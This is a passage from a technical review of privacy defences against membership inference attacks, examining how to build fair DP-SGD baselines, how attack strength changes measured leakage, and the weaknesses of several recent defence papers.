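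One likely cause is that DP-SGD directly limits the influence of unusual examples. A mislabelled image tends to produce a large gradient that few other images share. Clipping shortens it at every step and noise obscures part of what remains, while gradients shared by many images add up. Clipping alone isn't enough, since audits found very large leaks in networks trained with clipping but no noise. Leakage also rises steeply near 92% accuracy, which fits this explanation if the noise there is too small to hide a single image.

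*Stolen Memories* (2019) gave an early warning about this limit. It attacked DP-SGD models using their internal weights and found that the practical benefit of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". A large ε doesn't show whether a particular model leaks, so a trainer who uses DP-SGD as a heuristic defence has to measure that model's leakage.

### How much does augmentation contribute?

The complete recipe beats HAMP, but the comparison contains no ablation. Aerni and colleagues did not report how much a DP-SGD model without augmented copies would leak at the same accuracy.

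Augmentation can affect this comparison in two ways. If it raises accuracy at a given noise level, the trainer can add more noise before accuracy falls to that of the competing defence, and more noise should reduce leakage. Augmentation may also change how strongly the network memorises a canary at the same noise level.

Bao and Bindschaedler's reruns give some reason to expect the first effect, since the gain from augmented copies on CIFAR-10 grew as ε rose to 8. Nobody in these studies measured the gain at an ε in the thousands, where privacy noise is much lower and the ordinary benefits of augmentation might matter more. A gain of several points would be important here because DP-SGD's leakage depends strongly on the accuracy it has to reach.

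Group normalisation and weight averaging could also account for part of the advantage, so the evidence so far supports the recipe as a whole rather than any single technique. To separate their effects, someone would have to remove one technique at a time, adjust the noise until accuracy returned to 88% or 91%, and attack each model with the same canaries.

### Stronger attacks since 2024

An attack much more effective than LiRA against DP-SGD could overturn the ranking. The studies from 2025 and 2026 contain no such attack, but most of them tested different conditions.

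Rita and colleagues developed their new attack for someone who has one trained model and can't train others. The attacker looks at how the target model treats images that are similar to the canary but that it has not seen, rather than at how other models would treat the canary. These neighbours can be test-set images or altered versions of the canary made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They must be similar enough to the canary to be about as hard to classify, but not so similar that the model treats them as the memorised canary. An auditor with access to an early version of the model, from before it memorised much, can score the neighbours on that version.

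The table compares three attacks on CIFAR-10, again by the share of canary members identified at an FPR of 0.1%. The first is an older attack for a single model, and the second is the best version of the new attack.

| Attack | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Older single-model attack | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Neighbours scored on an early version | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| Offline LiRA | 69.2% | 12.2% |

RelaxLoss and DP-SGD look almost equally private under the older attack. The stronger attacks reveal a large difference, which supports the complaint that weak attacks had made heuristic defences look good. But the measured leakage of DP-SGD also rises almost twentyfold from the first attack to the third, so a low result from a weak attack is no more reassuring for DP-SGD than for any other method.

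*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) shows that LiRA and two of its main rivals are versions of one statistical test that differ in how many quantities they estimate for each example. The simpler versions beat LiRA with eight shadow models, but LiRA overtakes them at around 32 to 64 and is ahead at 254. LiRA's standard software also switches to a single variance for all examples when there are fewer than 64 shadow models. Brännvall makes this switch gradual, and the gain in the full version of the attack is largest near 64 models. A protocol with 64 models may therefore slightly understate leakage for every defence. In the DP-SGD tests, at an ε of about 6 to 9, all of the attacks performed close to random guessing.

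Two further studies found that better attacks lose their advantage under DP-SGD. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a clipping norm of 10 and noise multipliers of 0.2 and 0.5. The new attacks still beat the older ones at low false-positive rates, but the difference shrank as the noise grew. Clipping alone considerably reduced both the attacks' success and the model's accuracy. *DIME* (2026) attacks diffusion models trained on photographs of faces. Without differential privacy, its AUC was 8 to 15 points above that of the strongest earlier attack. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 and 10, the AUCs of all the attacks fell to nearly chance level.

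Neither study measured leakage on canaries chosen to be especially exposed, so both could have missed a few badly exposed individuals. *DIME* also used privacy budgets hundreds of times smaller than the lower budget in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Its test, on 1,000 training images without such canaries, is too limited to support its conclusion that DP-SGD is a complete defence for diffusion models.

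DP-SGD with a vacuous ε has also become a baseline for other kinds of defence. *Robust Privacy* (2026) ran it with an ε between 3.25 million and 115 million, and notes that comparisons at equal usefulness tend to end up in this range. The paper studies model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to infer sensitive facts about the person described in the input. DP-SGD limits what a model learns from its training examples but does little to limit what an answer reveals about the input, so a good result against membership inference doesn't imply a good result against model inversion.

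Ordinary methods against overfitting pose the most direct challenge to DP-SGD. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that combining data augmentation, dropout and weight decay makes LiRA much weaker without lowering accuracy, and that starting from a pre-trained network weakens it further. The paper argues that DP-SGD loses too much accuracy and needs too much computation for most real uses. It also reports that the set of examples LiRA flags at a very low FPR changes a great deal between training runs, so a single run can't reliably show which people are most exposed.

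That instability is a good reason to design canaries in advance instead of picking examples that an earlier attack flagged. The instability doesn't show whether ordinary regularisation protects the most vulnerable examples, because a method can greatly reduce average leakage while the model still memorises a mislabelled image. A direct test would be to train a regularised network and a tuned DP-SGD model to the same accuracy, then attack both with the same canaries.

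## How to set up a fair DP-SGD baseline

A weak enough DP-SGD baseline can make almost any defence look good. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, none of the original papers on the five heuristic defences compared its method with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fair comparison has to hold accuracy equal, along with the training techniques, tuning effort, public data, scope of protection, attack and compute, because they all affect the result.

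### Matching accuracy before comparing leakage

A model that guesses at random leaks nothing, so a leakage figure means little without the model's accuracy. A fair comparison of leakage uses DP-SGD with the noise lowered until it is as accurate as the rival defence. The accuracies have to match closely, because gaining the last point of accuracy can sharply increase DP-SGD's leakage. Training at several noise levels and plotting leakage against accuracy is safer, and also shows whether the rival reaches accuracies that DP-SGD can't.

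*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) applies this approach to a language model. Clipping and random batches can change a model even without noise, so the study trains a model with σ = 0 until its loss on held-out text matches that of ordinary training. It then does the same with a tiny noise multiplier of 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, and tunes the learning rate separately for each noise level. At equal loss, canaries written by a generator still revealed clear memorisation, while the other canaries showed so much less that the model would have looked private if the study had used only those.

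### Techniques, tuning and compute

The baseline should use every DP-SGD technique that evidence supports for the kind of data in question. For image networks trained from random weights, these are normalisation within each image, large batches, averaging over augmented copies and weight averaging. Together with weight standardisation, they raised De and colleagues' validation accuracy by almost 29 points at the same ε, which is enough to reverse a ranking. DP-SGD and the defence it is compared with should have access to the same augmentations. Otherwise, readers may credit the defence with accuracy that comes from crops and flips.

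Both methods also need the same number of tuning runs and the same validation set. For DP-SGD, the search must include the learning rate at each noise level, because the best rate decreases as ε decreases, as Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found.

DP-SGD can often reach higher accuracy with more compute, through larger batches and more augmented copies of each image. A DP-SGD baseline with ten times the compute of its rival would therefore have an unfair advantage. This need not be a problem in practice, since Aerni and colleagues found that their DP-SGD baseline used about as much compute as the most efficient defences they tested. Where compute does differ, the paper should report it for both methods and, if possible, add a DP-SGD run that uses the same amount as the rival.

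### Public data and what the guarantee protects

Pre-training on public images can add more accuracy than all the other techniques combined, so the DP-SGD baseline and the defence it is compared with should either use the same public data or use none. Aerni and colleagues chose the stricter option of using none, and required protection for all the training data. The same rule applies when a defence uses public data for another purpose, such as choosing which parts of a network to train.

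The baseline and the method compared with it must also protect the same unit. A guarantee for a single image is weaker than a guarantee for a person who contributed fifty images. Both values of ε should also use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Some methods protect only part of each record, such as the image but not its label.

### Using an equally strong attack

Each defence should be tested against the strongest attack available, adapted to that defence. The attacker's access, the false-positive rate, the rule for choosing exposed examples and the method for setting the attack's threshold should stay the same across defences. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* criticises many evaluations for setting the threshold with the target model's own membership labels, which a real attacker wouldn't have. It sets the threshold on shadow models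 instead.

The choice of attack can determine whether a privacy test detects leakage. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, de Carvalho Bertoli (2026) attacked models that predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The models came from a public contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had three privacy levels: no privacy, ε = 200 and ε = 10. At ε = 200, an attack based on LiRA alone lost its signal, but an attack that combined seven simpler attack models with the target's loss still found measurable leakage.

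The contest covered only 73 records, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The unprotected models also used batch normalisation and a different optimiser from the private ones, so part of the drop in leakage may come from these changes and not from the noise.

### When a very large ε is acceptable

A hospital that wants to promise its patients protection against future attacks has to fix a small ε, such as 1, before training. The relevant comparison is then the accuracy of methods proven to meet that same guarantee. This excludes heuristic defences, which have no such proof.

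When comparing how well DP-SGD and a heuristic defence resist known attacks, a very large ε is acceptable, because the heuristic defence offers no proof of privacy either. Aerni and colleagues note that some real deployments of differential privacy also use very large budgets, with an ε of about 50.

The paper should report ε in both cases. Many readers take "trained with differential privacy" to mean that a proof protects the data, and they can see from an ε of 3,558 that it doesn't. They can also judge from ε how far a better attack could raise the measured leakage, as one did for the soybean models. Other researchers can check ε only if the paper also gives δ, the noise multiplier, the sampling method and rate, the number of steps and the definition of neighbouring datasets.

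### A worked example: 82.96% against 56.4%

Rao and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and compare it with the 56.4% that De and colleagues obtained with DP-SGD. Both results use δ = 10⁻⁵, so Rao and colleagues' method seems to gain 26.6 points at the same privacy guarantee.

DP-SGD protects the whole record, both image and label, while Rao and colleagues' method treats the labels as public. They acknowledge that DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger. Their method is meant for cases such as chest X-rays whose diagnoses are already in a public registry. Without such a registry, the diagnosis may be the most sensitive part of the record.

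The DP-SGD figure is also four years old and comes from a different network. DP-RandP, which protects labels as well as images, reached 72.3% at ε = 1 in 2023. The lead over that result is 10.7 points. On SVHN, Rao and colleagues ran their own DP-SGD baseline without augmentation and got 86.75% at ε = 8. Li and colleagues' DP-SGD baseline used 16 augmented copies per image and reached 88.6%.

A 2024 method by Monir and Ghinita is a closer comparison because it also protects only the images. With the same network, optimiser and sampling rate, the newer method reached 88.17% accuracy at ε = 4, compared with 78.37% for the 2024 method. If both guarantees were valid, this would be good evidence that the newer method is better when labels are public.

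But Rao and colleagues' proof appears to have a gap. Their method randomises the class probabilities that the network assigns to each image, computes the loss from the randomised probabilities, and then computes the gradient. The proof treats this last step as post-processing, which requires that it not use the image again. For a network with a single layer, weights W and outputs z = Wx, the gradient of the loss ℓ is

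∂ℓ/∂W = (∂ℓ/∂z) · xᵀ

The randomisation affects only the first factor, so each row of the gradient is a random number times the private image x. Anyone who sees an update from a batch of one image can therefore recover the image up to scale. In a deeper network the image is harder to recover, but its features still enter the gradient without clipping or added noise. Rao and colleagues also use batch normalisation, which causes a problem similar to the one it causes in DP-SGD.

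The experiment shows that a network can learn CIFAR-10 well from randomised outputs when it has access to the true labels, but not that the method beats DP-SGD at equal privacy. Without a repaired proof, there is also no reason to accept that the released weights satisfy ε = 1, even for the images alone. An audit that looks for a particular image in the weight updates would be a useful next test.

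### What recent defence papers do

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of current practice, though they are too few to represent the whole field.

- Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, add noise to the outputs of a trained model, with more noise for confident predictions.
- Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, defend models that explain their predictions against attacks that exploit the explanations.
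- Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, protect language models that several parties fine-tune together.
- Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, remove unusual examples during DP-SGD training.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, mainly study how near-copies of a record confuse attacks, but they also measure DP-SGD as a defence.

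| Paper | DP-SGD baseline | Privacy setting | Baseline's accuracy | Leakage measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forough and Haddadi | None | – | – | All tested records, on average |
| Sharma and colleagues | Opacus, with no averaging over augmented copies described | ε = 100 | 40% on CIFAR-10, against 77% for the defence | All tested records, on average |
| Jiang and Shen | Only the noise varied | σ from 0.1 to 2 | Generally below the defence | 100 members and 100 non-members |
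| Modi and colleagues | The same training without the filter | ε = 10 | Almost the same as the defence | Planted canaries |
| Liu and colleagues | Shortened version of De and colleagues' recipe | ε from 1 to 64 | 57% at ε = 8 | Especially vulnerable records |

The baseline in *TIER* is far weaker than it needs to be. Sharma and colleagues trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and state that an ε below 100 added too much noise for useful training. Sander and colleagues reached 59.9% accuracy with 5,000 images at an ε of about 150, without augmentation. By their formula, the same settings with 10,000 images would give an ε of about 53, and the extra data should raise accuracy. On a two-class task of detecting forged faces, the DP-SGD model in *TIER* scores 26%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so either the baseline or the reported figure must be wrong.

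Against the CIFAR-10 models, the attack was right 49–52% of the time with DP-SGD and 53–56% of the time with TIER. The DP-SGD models leaked slightly less but were 37 percentage points less accurate, so these results don't show which method would be better at equal accuracy. The attack is also too weak to reveal serious exposure. Even without a defence, it found at most 0.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

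Forough and Haddadi list DP-SGD as a method with a high loss of accuracy but leave it out of their experiments. They use LiRA with five shadow models trained without the defence. However, they fit one pair of distributions to the pooled losses of all examples, which removes the per-example comparison that makes LiRA strong. Their summary score is the average reduction in success over six attacks, minus the loss of accuracy. If five weak attacks each became 12 points less successful and the strongest attack was unaffected, the average reduction would still be ten points.

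*FISGuard*'s comparison of its defence with DP-SGD is unequal in two ways. Jiang and Shen varied DP-SGD's noise by a factor of 20 but kept the learning rate fixed. Their defence also uses 2,000 public texts to choose a small set of directions in which the model may learn from private data. DP-SGD could train within the same directions, which would be a fairer baseline and perhaps a better defence. The test also has only 100 non-members, so it can't measure false-positive rates between zero and 1%.

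Modi and colleagues have the best-controlled comparison, because their defence and baseline differ only in the filter. The filter uses a model already trained with DP-SGD to score how unusual each example looks, then drops the highest-scoring ones. Suppose it always drops 100 examples, and one example is added to the dataset. If the new example is among those dropped, the example previously ranked hundredth stays in the data; otherwise the new example stays. In both cases, the filtered datasets with and without the addition differ by one example, so ε doesn't change.

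After filtering, the audits' lower bound on ε was close to zero for many canaries, with almost no loss of accuracy. The bound is low partly because the filter removes the canaries, so the result is weak evidence about unusual examples that remain. Modi and colleagues therefore designed canaries to evade the filter and checked whether other examples become more exposed. In both tests, leakage was lower than with unfiltered DP-SGD. They also report that the filter does little harm to minority groups if the groups are large enough or the filter drops few examples.

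Liu and colleagues also follow good practice by identifying vulnerable records with one set of models and measuring leakage on another, so a record can't count as exposed just because of a lucky attack. Their DP-SGD model is a less convincing baseline, since De and colleagues' full recipe reached 79.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

Other researchers clearly know of the criticism by Aerni and colleagues. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) repeats it at length and accepts well-tuned DP-SGD as a reasonable defence. Practice has changed less. Two of the five papers measure leakage on exposed records, and only the one whose defence is itself a form of DP-SGD compares models of nearly equal accuracy. None of the three purely heuristic defences is compared with a strong DP-SGD baseline.

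### The case against requiring a full baseline

The compute required is a serious objection. Liu and colleagues shortened De and colleagues' recipe because the full version takes too much compute for studies that train many shadow models, and they trained more than 1,500 themselves. Bao and Bindschaedler found that a pass over CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and augmentation took about 94 times as long as an ordinary pass. At that rate, training 64 models would take as long as about 6,000 ordinary runs with the same number of passes. A small laboratory can't be expected to do this for every comparison.

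The compute required depends heavily on the software and settings, however, as Aerni and colleagues' much lower estimate shows. They used eight copies per image instead of 16 and released their code, which others can build on. Researchers can also search for good settings with small batches, as Sander and colleagues did, and use the full recipe only for the final models. A team that still can't run the full recipe should report its baseline's accuracy next to the best published figure, and not claim to have beaten DP-SGD.

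Nobody can say with confidence what the full recipe is for data other than images. Gene variants have no equivalent of a crop or a flip, shuffling the columns of a table made a language model worse, and even on medical images several parts of the CIFAR-10 recipe failed to help. A baseline for such data is fair if researchers tune it as hard as their own method and list the techniques they tried. A poor result then shows that DP-SGD did badly with a known amount of effort, but doesn't prove that it must do badly.

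Some defences also have merits that a comparison of accuracy and leakage misses. Forough and Haddadi's method works on models already in use, whereas DP-SGD would require retraining them. For a company that can't retrain its model, the useful comparisons are with other ways of changing the outputs and with doing nothing. The method still needs to be tested on exposed examples by an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise tenfold. Forough and Haddadi assume the service prevents repeated queries, and suggest storing the first noisy answer and returning it each time.

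The comparison should also include ordinary training without overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss closely tracks LiRA's success. A developer can therefore use the ratio to estimate average leakage, and to check whether a well-regularised network already does as well as a new defence, without training any shadow models. Because the ratio is an average, it can't replace an attack on the most exposed examples.
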